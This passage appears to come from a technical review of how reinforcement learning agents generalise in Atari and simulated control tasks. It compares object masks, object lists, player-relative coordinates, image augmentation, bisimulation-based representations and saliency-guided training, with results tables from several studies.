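In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and shoots enemy objects. The masks remove the river. Removing it seemed harmless in the original game, where masked agents scored between 7,939 and 8,160 and pixel agents scored 7,849.

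The experimenters then replaced the winding river with a straight one of constant width. The pixel agents trained with PPO scored 6,689, while the masked agents fell to between 2,705 and 2,932. The change did not simply make the game harder, because a DQN agent that could see the river improved from 8,987 to 13,066.

The masked agents had apparently learned the river's usual course through repeated play, and they could not see that it had changed. The mask caused memorisation in this case, because an agent that cannot see the banks to steer by them can do well only by remembering where they are. In Hüyük and colleagues' terms, the input was under-specific, and no policy could have detected the river's new course before the agent ran into it.

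The result for Ms. Pac-Man is more complicated. The masks delete the maze, so an agent sees the characters moving over a black screen. The agents trained on the first maze and were tested on three later ones that none of them had reached in training.

| Input | First maze | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3,174 | 168 | 561 | 101 |
| Object masks | 5,880 | 435 | 310 | 254 |
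| Binary masks | 4,833 | 426 | 331 | 664 |
| Class masks | 4,549 | 384 | 419 | 491 |
| Planes | 7,188 | 264 | 120 | 138 |

On the first maze, every masked agent beat the pixel agents, and agents given planes scored more than twice as high as the pixel agents. The agents could learn where the walls were from experience because the walls never moved. The developers conclude that an explicit picture of the maze isn't always necessary. That holds for the first maze, but the agents given planes lost at least about 96% of their score on each new one.

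The pixel agents also did badly, although their input included the new walls. They had trained on a single maze, so they had never needed to learn how walls in general restrict movement. Adding the walls back to a masked input would therefore make generalisation possible, but the agent would also need to train on several mazes.

Some deletions are less risky. In Skiing, a plain rectangle hides which way the skier is pointing, but scores changed little. The agent receives four successive frames and can infer the skier's direction from the movement between them. That information is still available when the game is altered, whereas a memorised maze stops being useful when its walls change.

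Masking therefore involves a trade-off. The theoretical case for deleting nuisance inputs holds only if the informative input remains and no other remaining input is a misleading substitute for it. The first condition fails in River Raid, and the second fails in Pong.

### Who decides what counts as an object

OCCAM takes its objects from software called OCAtari. *OCAtari* (2023) explains that research of this kind often treats static things, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man and the walls in Pong, as background. Leaving out the walls causes no difficulty in Pong, but the same convention can remove something essential in another game, so OCAtari supplies pictures of the screen as well as descriptions of the objects.

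With masks, someone who knows the game decides in advance what an agent may see. This partly explains why masks work, and it makes the comparison with pixels uneven. In Freeway, pixel agents must learn from reward alone that the cars matter, while masked agents start with the cars already picked out. An experimenter who knew that the lamp was irrelevant in the key game could leave it out, but a general rule for finding objects would probably include it.

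Dividing objects into types can also cause failures. In Amidar, the developers changed the enemy warriors into pigs without changing how they behaved. Agents with binary masks scored 520 before the change and 531 after it. Planes had been among the most robust inputs when colours changed, but here the scores of agents using them fell from 526 to 108. This is probably because the software treats pigs as a separate type and puts them in a plane that was seldom or never filled during training, leaving the usual enemy plane empty.

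### What detection errors would do

The Atari results depend on object-finding software made specifically for these games. The software evidently still found the objects after the experimenters changed how they looked, since the agents given binary masks kept their scores. A detector that works from pixels could fail after such a change, which would alter the agent's input too.

Occasional mistakes need not matter much. Suppose a detector misses the ball in Pong in 5% of frames, independently each time. In a stack of four frames, the ball is missing at least once with probability

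1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

but the chance that fewer than two frames show it is only about 0.0005. The agent can therefore nearly always see the ball at two moments and work out its direction. Errors caused by a new appearance are more serious, because they are not independent. A detector that doesn't recognise a repainted ball will probably miss it in all four frames.

Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, measured how accurately a semantic segmentation network trained on one map of the first-person shooting game Doom labels new surroundings. Such a network labels every pixel with the type of thing it belongs to. Huang compared its labels with the correct ones supplied by the game. For each type, the score is the area where the predicted and correct labels overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. These scores are averaged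 over the types, and a perfect result is 1. The network scored 0.846 on the training map and 0.683 on a complex new one.

Putting such a network in front of an agent can therefore move the generalisation problem from the agent to the detector. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen et al., 2026) makes this objection more generally about methods that remove unnecessary information, because nobody knows how well the function that removes it will work on new observations. The paper's own method builds a learned mask into the policy network.

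Even an apparently accurate detector may bring little benefit. Huang discusses an earlier Doom study whose segmentation network reached an overlap of 0.982 on its own test data. Agents that used its predicted labels barely outperformed agents that used pixels, and replacing the predicted labels with perfect ones brought a larger improvement. Huang suspects that the test data didn't represent actual play and that shrinking the coloured label images introduced errors. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) used masks from a pretrained segmentation model in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, and their Atari scores likewise only matched those of their pixel-based baselines.

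One way to limit the damage is to keep the pixels and add the object information, as in Frostbite. In Huang's experiments with perfect labels from the game, agents given only the labels did about as well as agents given colour images. Agents given both did significantly better on the training map and on new maps.

Several of OCCAM's developers and their colleagues have since returned to planes, which they now call object channels. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) found that these channels make Atari agents substantially more robust to altered games while keeping their scores in the original games competitive. Agents given both the channels and raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone, and needed less experience to learn.

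An agent with both inputs can still see a river bank or a maze wall that the detector ignores. It can also see the wallpaper and the timer, so it could learn to rely on them, which a mask would prevent.

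## Comparisons of object lists and coordinate frames

Masks and object channels still give the agent an image, whereas an object list gives it a few numbers for each object, with no background or texture to memorise. The agents that used such a list still lost every point against the frozen opponent in Pong, so an agent can also learn the wrong rule from numbers. How well it generalises depends heavily on which objects the list includes and where their positions are measured from.

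### From the screen to a list

In *OCAtari*, each entry in the object list gives an object's type, position, width, height and colour. Some entries hold more, such as the direction a skier faces. Programs usually calculate speed by subtracting an object's previous position from its current one. With columns and rows numbered from the bottom left, the list for the first level of the key game would be player (1, 1), key (6, 3) and lamp (6, 4).

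The software can build the list from the image or from the console's memory. The image method searches for known colours in known regions. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score have the same colour, so the software separates them by where they appear. The memory method reads positions from the console's memory. To find out what each byte means, the developers let agents play while the image method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes and watched what moved on the screen.

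Reading memory is about 50 times faster than the image method, and it can follow an object that blinks or passes behind another. On seven games, the two methods agreed with an average F1 score of 94%, where F1 penalises both missed and false detections. Two detectors that had learned to find objects without labels scored 31% and 77%. Most experiments with object lists therefore start from much cleaner data than those detectors could supply.

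### Rules about objects

Before deep reinforcement learning, *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) proposed describing a task by its objects and their interactions. In the key game, a table of what each of four moves does on each of 64 squares needs 256 entries. One rule about objects can replace the 64 entries for moving right: the player moves one square unless a wall is in the way.

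Diuk and colleagues gave an algorithm for learning in games without randomness and proved a polynomial bound on how much experience it needs. The blog post *A Machine to Play Pitfall* describes a demonstration in which their system learned to play the Atari-era game, though probably without finding all the treasure.

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns rules of this sort for Breakout. The program represents each object, or part of one, by a set of yes-or-no attributes. A schema is a rule that predicts a certain attribute or reward if certain attributes are present nearby and the agent takes a certain action. The conditions refer to neighbours within a fixed distance, so the same rule applies anywhere on the screen. The program chooses actions by working backwards from a reward that seems reachable, rather than by learning a policy.

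The program trained on 100,000 frames of a small version of Breakout. Kansky and colleagues compared it with A3C, a neural-network method that trained on 200,000 frames of the standard version. Some A3C agents also received object information as extra image channels. None of them trained on the altered games.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
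| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Target bricks that move when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

Schema Networks clearly transferred well, but the comparison with A3C is weak. Without A3C's score on standard Breakout, we can't tell how much skill it lost and how much it had never learned. It trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with 40 million in the Atari experiments with masks. Schema Networks also learn the game's rules and plan with them, which A3C does not, so their lead can't be attributed to the input alone.

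Comparing the two A3C columns better isolates the effect of the input. Object information seems to have helped with the raised paddle and the three balls, but not with the other changes. Even those gains are uncertain because the scores varied so widely.

Kansky and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about short training in another test, where they trained both methods to convergence. In the training version, some brick colours earned a point and others lost one, and the colours were scattered at random. They then tested the methods with all the bricks that earned a point on one side. Schema Networks averaged 5.77, A3C with objects 1.55 and A3C with images −3.80.

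Kansky and colleagues acknowledge that their games had no randomness and that the program received every object's state without error. Their method for learning schemas also needs data in which the same situation always has the same outcome, a condition that sticky actions would violate.

### Ways to memorise a list

A simple network receives the list as one row of numbers, with separate weights for each place in the row. If the key is always the second entry, the network can learn to move towards whatever is listed second. It would then go to the lamp if a detector listed the lamp second.

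An agent can identify a level from absolute positions, measured from a corner of the screen, as reliably as from its wallpaper. In the key game's three training levels, the key is at (6, 3), (6, 5) and (6, 7). The agent could memorise a route for each of these coordinates. It could also ignore the key and turn upwards at column 6, as it could when the step counter was covered.

The list can also include shortcuts such as the lamp or the opponent's paddle, and Atari lists may contain the score and the number of lives. OCAtari has a setting that leaves out such displays, but it can't identify a misleading object within the game.

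### Removing a misleading concept by hand

SCoBots, the agents with readable decision trees, let a person make that choice. During training, a small network learns to choose actions from the relations between objects, and another program then converts the network into the tree. The tree for Pong contained decisions that depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues then found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during random play.

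A user can remove a whole object, a property such as colour, a type of relation, or one relation between a particular pair of objects. The narrowest fix in Pong would remove only the distance between the paddles. That might not be enough if both paddles' positions stayed in the list, because a network can calculate the distance by subtracting one from the other. In the Pong experiment, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list.

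The repaired agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for unrepaired ones, and could play when the opponent was invisible. Losing sight of the opponent therefore did little harm to their play, even though they could no longer aim away from it. They won points with steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

The method requires someone who understands the game. Delfosse and colleagues drew up a separate list of removals for each of nine games, and not all of them helped. In Boxing, the score fell from 97.1 to 69.0, possibly because the shortened list had no previous positions or speeds, so the agent could not see how the boxers were moving. In Seaquest, the score rose from 1,055 to 2,411, and training time fell from about 25 hours to 9 because the program had fewer relations to compute. Scores also rose in Kangaroo and Skiing, but there the agents also received extra rewards,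 so the gains may not be due to the removals alone.

Extra rewards can also correct the Pong shortcut without removing anything. When Delfosse and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball, the agents no longer relied on the opponent. This also works only if someone already knows to focus on the ball.

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds SCoBots with object detectors trained without labels. The agents therefore no longer depend on game memory, but a person still has to decide which concepts are misleading.

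Leaving out relations between objects, such as distances, harmed decision trees in six of nine games but networks in only one, since a network can compute a distance from two positions. However, the network has to learn this computation during training, and what it learns may hold only in the parts of the screen that training covered.

### Measuring positions from the player

Derstroff and colleagues do the subtraction before the network receives the list. They choose a reference object, usually the player, and describe every object relative to it:

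relative position = R(pᵢ − pₐ)

relative velocity = R(vᵢ − vₐ)

Here pᵢ and vᵢ are the position and velocity of object i, and pₐ and vₐ are those of the reference object. R rotates the scene so that the reference object always faces the same way. The Atari experiments use only the subtraction, without the rotation. The object's type does not change.

In the Atari game Asterix, the player collects objects, such as cauldrons, that move along horizontal rows. The invented pixel positions below describe three scenes with a cauldron to the player's right.

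| Scene | Player | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 50) | (75, 50) | (35, 0) |
| Whole screen shifted by (12, −8) | (52, 42) | (87, 42) | (35, 0) |
| Same arrangement on another row | (64, 98) | (99, 98) | (35, 0) |

If the player moves 2 pixels right per step and the cauldron moves 1 pixel left, the cauldron's velocity relative to the player is (−3, 0) in every scene. With absolute coordinates, the three scenes are three different inputs, and the agent has to learn separately to move right in each.

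The shifted screen gives an identical input because any shift b cancels:

(pᵢ + b) − (pₐ + b) = pᵢ − pₐ

Velocities stay the same because the shift moves the previous and current positions equally. A policy that receives identical inputs assigns the same probabilities to its actions, whatever its weights. Training on many shifted screens could make that outcome likely but could not guarantee it.

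In the key game, an agent that receives only the relative positions of the key and the lamp can't tell which column it is in, so it can't learn to go right until column 6. But it can learn to follow the lamp, which starts at (5, 3) when the key is at (5, 2). The agent also gets no practice with a key to its left, because every training level starts the agent in the left-hand column and the shortest routes never pass the key.

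Fixed objects can reintroduce absolute position into a list of relative positions. If the list included a tree that never moved, the agent could work out its own column from the tree's relative position. Derstroff and colleagues consider such landmarks useful because some games require an agent to know where it is. However, landmarks also give an agent another way to memorise a layout.

### Scores on 13 Atari games

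Derstroff and colleagues tested both coordinate systems with a simple network and with a transformer. The transformer applies the same weights to every entry in the list, combines information between entries and averages the results. All agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames, with five training runs per game. The human-normalised score puts the games on a common scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

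Random play therefore scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. The table averages the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Absolute coordinates | Relative coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Convolutional network with pixels | 0.69 | not tested |

Both networks did worse than the pixel agents when given accurate object positions in absolute coordinates, but better when given relative coordinates. The simple network gained less from the change, which fits the finding that networks can compute relations themselves. However, SCoBots supplied relations alongside absolute positions, whereas relative coordinates replace them.

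The overall score doesn't show how much the results differed between games. The transformer with relative coordinates averaged 213,542 points in Asterix, compared with 10,848 with absolute coordinates and 2,800 for the pixel agents. It also beat the pixel agents in Breakout, Gopher and Tennis. But the pixel agents had higher averages in eight of the 13 games, though some of the differences were small. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the object list leaves out the maze, the pixel agents scored 3,907 and the transformer scored 2,449.

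These are scores in the training games. They show that relative coordinates often make a game easier to learn, but they don't measure generalisation.

### Shifted screens and reordered lists

To measure generalisation, Derstroff and colleagues tested the trained agents with the whole scene shifted, with the object list shuffled, and on ten game variations from HackAtari. The table gives the share of the original score that each agent lost.

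| Agent | Shifted screen | Shuffled list | HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | not applicable | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute | 50% | about 0% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | about 1% | about 0% | 4% |

The losses of 1% and 5% on shifted screens are random variation between episodes, because the inputs were the same as before. This condition therefore confirms the algebra and shows how much the other agents lose when the screen shifts. The pixel agents lost the most. Convolutional filters respond the same way everywhere on the screen, but the network's later layers have separate weights for each location, so their output can still depend on where objects are.

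The outcome of the shuffling test also follows from each network's design. A simple network cannot recognise that two entries have swapped places, whatever coordinates they use, while the transformer's average is the same in any order. The result matters when a detector returns objects in a changing order, but it is not evidence that the simple network memorised levels.

The HackAtari results are more informative because the algebra does not guarantee them. In a version of Freeway with stopped cars, switching from the original game reduced the scores of the networks using absolute coordinates from 31 to 8 for the transformer and from 31 to 0 for the simple network. With relative coordinates, both networks still scored 32. When the experimenters hid the opponent in Pong, the agents using absolute coordinates fell from 18 to about −20, while the scores of those using relative coordinates did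 not drop.

The Pong result suggests that the relative agents had learned to follow the ball. The formula does not explain why, since the opponent's height relative to the player predicts the right move nearly as well as the ball's does. Freezing the opponent would be a more direct test, but it was not among the ten variations.

Relative coordinates did not help with a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The transformer's score fell from 2,449 to 214 points and the simple network's from 3,643 to 241. As with the masks, the input left out the walls and the agents had trained on only one maze.

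### Choosing the reference object

Derstroff and colleagues built a game called Tag to test how much the choice of reference object matters. The player chases a moving target around a square arena that also holds five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. Each object in Tag faces a particular direction, so the experimenters used the rotation as well as the subtraction. The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps.

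| Positions measured from | Transformer | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Absolute coordinates | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Measuring coordinates from a landmark makes the input immune to shifts of the whole scene, just as measuring from the player does. But within an unshifted arena the landmark never moves, so coordinates measured from it differ from absolute ones only by a fixed change of frame. The agents did no better with them than with absolute coordinates. The gain in Tag must therefore come from describing the scene relative to something that matters for the decision, not from immunity to shifts.

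A person has to pick the object from which positions are measured in each game. Derstroff and colleagues used the ball in a simulated table-football game where the agent controls eleven figures. Their transformer using these relative positions conceded 73 of 50,000 goals against one using absolute coordinates.

In Tag, the transformer with player-centred coordinates also caught about 22 targets with either no distractors or ten in the arena. This shows that it can ignore extra objects, but the distractors moved independently of the target, so nothing in training rewarded the agent for following them. An object that always stayed beside the target, such as a lamp, would be a harder test.

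### Why the pixel agents lost so little

Pixel agents lost 7% on HackAtari in the study by Derstroff and colleagues, but often lost most of their score in the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the choice of variations. For their comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues deliberately chose 15 variations on which most agents had done worse and people were expected to do at least as well as before. Only one of these, in Frostbite, is among the ten that Derstroff and colleagues used.

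Three more of the ten appear in the wider set of variations from 2025. The pixel agents trained with PPO mostly behaved alike on the four that the studies share.

| Variation | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
| Boxing: boxers swap places | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite: ice floes repositioned | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

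The pixel agents in the newer study therefore collapsed in two games. The overall figure does not show this because it leaves out the worst and best quarters of the results. A plain average of the ten games, calculated from their mean scores, gives a loss of about 18%. Many of the other changes are also mild, such as removing one shield in Space Invaders or varying where the kangaroo starts.

The two studies use different formulas as well. Derstroff and colleagues calculate the share of the score that an agent keeps as

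(altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

while the 2025 formula subtracts the score of random play. The choice matters most in games where random play scores far above the minimum. When the player's colour changed in Boxing, a pixel agent in the 2025 study fell from 99 to −1, about the level of random play. By the 2025 formula it lost its whole advantage. Taking −100 as the lowest possible score, the newer formula gives

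(−1 + 100) / (99 + 100) ≈ 0.50

or a loss of only half. This doesn't explain the 7%, though, because the pixel agents' Boxing score hardly changed in the newer study.

Longer training may account for some of the remaining difference. Most agents in the 2025 study trained for 200 million frames, five times as many as in the 2026 study. They also had higher scores in games such as Ms. Pac-Man, so their scores could fall further.

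Results for pixel agents in Pong still conflict. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents fell to the level of random play when the opponent was invisible, but Derstroff and colleagues found that theirs scored 17 both before and after the change. The two groups may have hidden the paddle differently, or their agents may have learned different rules. Neither paper explains the difference, so the newer result is not good evidence that pixel agents don't use the shortcut.

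### Errors in the positions

Derstroff and colleagues took every Atari position from the game's memory and assumed it was correct. Delfosse and colleagues tested less reliable lists by removing each object with a probability of 5% and adding random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Networks trained on these lists still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

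Relative coordinates may be more sensitive to such errors, since each relative position combines the errors of two objects. If these are independent, the standard deviation rises to

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels

A relative velocity depends on four measured positions, two for each object, so its error has a standard deviation of 6 pixels per step. That could be larger than the movement of a slow object. With relative coordinates, an error in the player's position also shifts every other entry, whereas with absolute coordinates it affects only the player's own.

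Failing to detect the player causes a bigger problem because there is then nothing to measure positions from. At a miss rate of 5%, this would happen in one frame in twenty unless the program reused the player's last known position.

### Centring and cropping the picture

An agent can also have a player-centred view without an object list. *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020) applies three changes to the image. Translation keeps the player in the same place, rotation keeps the player facing forward, and cropping removes everything beyond a certain distance. Translation and rotation do to pixels what the subtraction and R do to coordinates. After training on only five levels of a highly random game, the agent could beat up to 90% of new levels.

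All three changes contributed. Cropping probably helps partly because centring alone leaves the player's absolute position visible. To centre the player and still show the key game's whole eight-by-eight grid, the picture must be fifteen squares wide, with blank space beyond the edges of the grid. An agent could then work out its column from the width of the blank space. A narrow crop hides the edges except when the player is close to them.

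The crop can also hide information the agent needs. If the agent saw only two squares in each direction, the key would be out of view at the start of all three training levels. Pressing right five times would still bring the agent to the key's column, so the crop would encourage the replay policy. The 2020 paper therefore leaves open how well the method works in games where distant information matters more.

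Nor does a centred crop stop an agent with a memory from recognising familiar levels, as the results from RandomMazes suggest.

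## Experiments that keep full images but discourage reliance on appearance

Object lists, masks and crops all depend on someone choosing what the agent may see, and a bad choice can hide something important, such as a river bank or a distant key. Another approach keeps the full image and changes the training so that the network gains less from relying on the specific appearance of the training images. The input then still includes useful details, such as the walls of a maze, along with irrelevant ones, such as background patterns.

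Researchers usually test these methods by changing a task's appearance after training. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, for example, uses simulated robots such as a two-legged walker. The agent trains against one fixed background and is then tested with random colours or with videos playing behind the robot. The robot, the physics and the reward stay the same. Scores run up to 1,000.

### Altering the training images

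Image augmentation makes random changes to the training images that should not affect which action is right. Cutout, which helped in CoinRun, is one example. A random shift moves the picture by a few pixels, and a random crop keeps only part of it. Random convolution passes the picture through a small filter with random weights, which alters colours and textures but leaves shapes in place. A random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph:

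new image = 0.5 × observation + 0.5 × photograph

Small shifts and crops often speed up learning, but most stronger changes to the images slow it down or make it collapse. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traced part of this problem to the targets used in methods such as DQN. Each target depends on the value estimated for the next image, so randomly altering that image also changes the target.

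Suppose the player in the key game moves to a square beside the key. The correct target for that move is 0.99, because a reward of 1 is one step away. If the network estimates 0.7 for one recoloured version of the next image and 1.2 for another, the targets are 0.69 and 1.19. The network trains on these wrong targets, and the errors carry into later ones. Hansen and colleagues also found that the altered images can dominate training when the network fits them poorly, which makes its estimates worse for ordinary images too.

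Their method, SVEA, calculates the target y from the next image s′ without the strong alteration. It then trains the network to reach that target from both the ordinary current image s and its altered version τ(s):

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

loss = ½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(τ(s), a) − y)²

Hansen and colleagues compared this with ordinary augmentation on a simulated robot arm. The tests changed the colours, lighting, background and camera position. The table gives success rates for a convolutional network.

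| Training method | Reach a mark, training | Reach a mark, test | Push a cube, training | Push a cube, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| Random convolution, applied throughout | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| Random convolution with SVEA | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

Applying random convolution throughout helped agents on the reaching test, but they hardly learned to push the cube. SVEA kept most of the training performance and did best in both tests.

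The choice of augmentation still mattered. On the DMControl tasks with random colours, SVEA averaged 895 with random convolution and 889 with overlays. With video backgrounds, it averaged 687 with random convolution and 848 with overlays. Augmentation seems to help most when it resembles the change made at test time, so the experimenter has to guess that change in advance.

In the key game, random convolution might not prevent the wallpaper policy. It can turn blue stripes green, but the stripes still identify the level. An experimenter could make the wallpaper uninformative by showing each level with the other levels' wallpaper.

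### When an augmentation removes needed information

For an augmentation to be safe, it must leave the value of every action unchanged:

Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a)

Mirroring the image violates this condition in the key game, because the key moves to the other side but each button still does the same thing. Recolouring violates it wherever colour distinguishes objects that behave differently.

Suppose that touching a red enemy costs 1, touching a blue friend of the same shape earns 1, and the two are equally common. If training paints every object red or blue at random, colour no longer predicts the reward, and the best estimate for either object is 0. If half the training images keep their true colours, as in SVEA, a red object is an enemy three times out of four. Assuming that the network can't tell which images have been altered, its best estimate for touching a red object is

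0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5

The agent would still prefer blue objects, but it would underestimate the danger of red ones by half. It would run into a red enemy to collect a prize worth 0.7, expecting to gain 0.2 but losing 0.3.

Recolouring does less harm when another cue identifies the object. The robot arm's target was a red mark. Random convolution changed its colour, but the agents still found it, presumably by its shape or position.

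### Grouping images by what follows them

Augmentation requires a person to list the changes that don't matter. A different method tries to infer them from the rewards. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained a network to give two images similar internal descriptions when they lead to similar rewards and similar futures. The method builds on the bisimulation distance between two states:

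d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [(1 − c)|R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c W(P(sᵢ, a), P(sⱼ, a))]

R is the immediate reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure that movement, so the definition is recursive. When each action has only one possible outcome, W is the distance between the two next states.

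Take a level of the key game with the player directly to the left of the key, drawn once with striped wallpaper and once with dotted. Every action brings the same reward in both pictures and leads to another matching pair, so their distance is 0. Now compare the striped picture with one in which the player is a square further left. Moving right reaches the key in the first picture but only the neighbouring square in the second. With c = 0.5, the distance is

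0.5 × |1 − 0| + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

where the last 0.5 is the distance between a finished episode and a state next to the key. The wallpaper makes no difference to the distance, while one step of progress makes a large one.

Computing the maximum over all actions is impractical for images, so Zhang and colleagues compared the actions that the agent actually took. For two images with descriptions zᵢ and zⱼ and rewards rᵢ and rⱼ, the network minimises

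loss = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW)²

Here W compares the next descriptions that a learned model predicts. In tests with videos playing behind simulated robots, the method coped with distractions better than methods that learn by reconstructing the image. It also learned to ignore clouds and weather in a driving simulator.

This loss gives little guidance when rewards are rare, as in the key game, where most steps bring none. If every reward in a batch is zero, the network can reduce the loss to zero by giving all the images the same description. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) examines this problem.

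Comparing only the results of the actions taken can also hide differences in which action is correct. If the key is one square to the left in one picture and one square to the right in another, a competent agent earns 1 immediately in both, so the practical version of the distance is 0 even though the correct actions are opposite. Zhang and colleagues' method also trains the network through value estimates, which should push the two descriptions apart again.

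Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by comparing the best actions instead of the rewards:

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γW(next states under the best policy)

D measures how much the best policies differ in the two states. The pictures with the key on opposite sides now have a distance of at least 1. If two levels look different and give different rewards for the same key, the reward-based distance separates them but this one doesn't. During training, the network learns to represent each image similarly to its closest match in another level and differently from dissimilar images.

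Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance from it. The obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 tasks. Agents trained on 18 of them and were tested on the other 268. The training tasks were spread widely over the range, clustered in one part of it, or chosen at random. The table shows the share of new tasks they solved.

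| Training method | Spread widely | Clustered | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and L2 regularisation | 17.8% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Policy similarity | 33.6% | 9.3% | 37.7% |
| Random convolution | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| Random convolution and reward-based similarity | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

These tests move the obstacle, so they measure generalisation to new layouts as well as new images. Random convolution helped even though the test tasks differed only in obstacle position and floor height, so its benefit went beyond practice with unfamiliar colours. Policy similarity improved the results much further, while reward-based similarity made them worse.

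Agarwal and colleagues also proved that if an agent copies the best action from the most similar training state, its total difference from the best policy is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times d*. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 199, so the guarantee is useful only when the match is very close. Checking the match also requires the best policy for the new level, which the agent doesn't have.

Policy similarity would do little to discourage the replay policy in the key game. The shortest routes in all three training levels can begin with the same moves, five right and two up, so the method treats the three starting pictures as similar wherever the key is.

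### Basing the value estimate on marked pixels

Saliency maps can be part of training as well as a way to diagnose an agent. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called SGQN that marks the pixels with the strongest effect on the network's value estimate. It turns the marks into a mask M, with 1 for the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and adds a penalty to the usual value loss:

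L_C = E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so s ⊙ M is the image with all unmarked pixels blanked out. If the network estimates 0.9 from the full image and 0.4 from the marked pixels alone, the penalty is 0.25. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on the unmarked pixels.

A further loss trains the network to predict the mask from an augmented version of the image:

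L_SL = E[BCE(M̂(τ(s), a), M(s, a))]

M̂ is the predicted mask, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. To predict the mask well, the network has to locate the important pixels even under an overlay. Better descriptions of the image should produce sharper masks, which make the first penalty more useful.

On the harder DMControl video test, which replaces the ground and shadows as well as the background, SGQN averaged 748 and SVEA 468. SAC (soft actor-critic), the learning algorithm both methods build on, scored 125. Adding only the first loss to SAC raised its score to 362, and adding only the second raised it to 375, so the two losses clearly worked better together.

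*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to agents that first learn without a task reward. Its agents, trained on clean backgrounds, outperformed two earlier methods when the walker's colours changed.

The mask comes from the network itself, however, so it can reinforce a mistake. An agent that follows the opponent's paddle in Pong would mark the paddle as important, and L_C would encourage the agent to rely on it more. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good saliency maps from the start.

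### Masks from pretrained segmentation models

A mask can also come from a model that was not trained on the agent's task. In its review of earlier work, *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes SAM-G (2023), which uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects, to pick out the objects that matter to the task. It also describes DeGuV (2025), which instead uses depth to mask out irrelevant parts of the scene.

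These methods don't use the agent's value estimates to determine the mask, so the agent's early mistakes can't distort it. They also avoid the hand-written detectors used for the Atari masks. But a segmentation model would outline the lamp as readily as the key, so someone or something still has to choose between them.

Like the Atari object masks, a mask that keeps the pixels inside each outline keeps the object's colour and texture. It therefore mainly protects an agent from changes outside the outlines, as long as the model still outlines the right objects.

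### Consistent predictions under altered images

A change of background can reduce performance more in agents that plan ahead. TD-MPC2, for example, turns each image into a vector called a latent and predicts how that vector will change after each action. If a new background distorts the first latent, the error carries over into the predictions for later steps.

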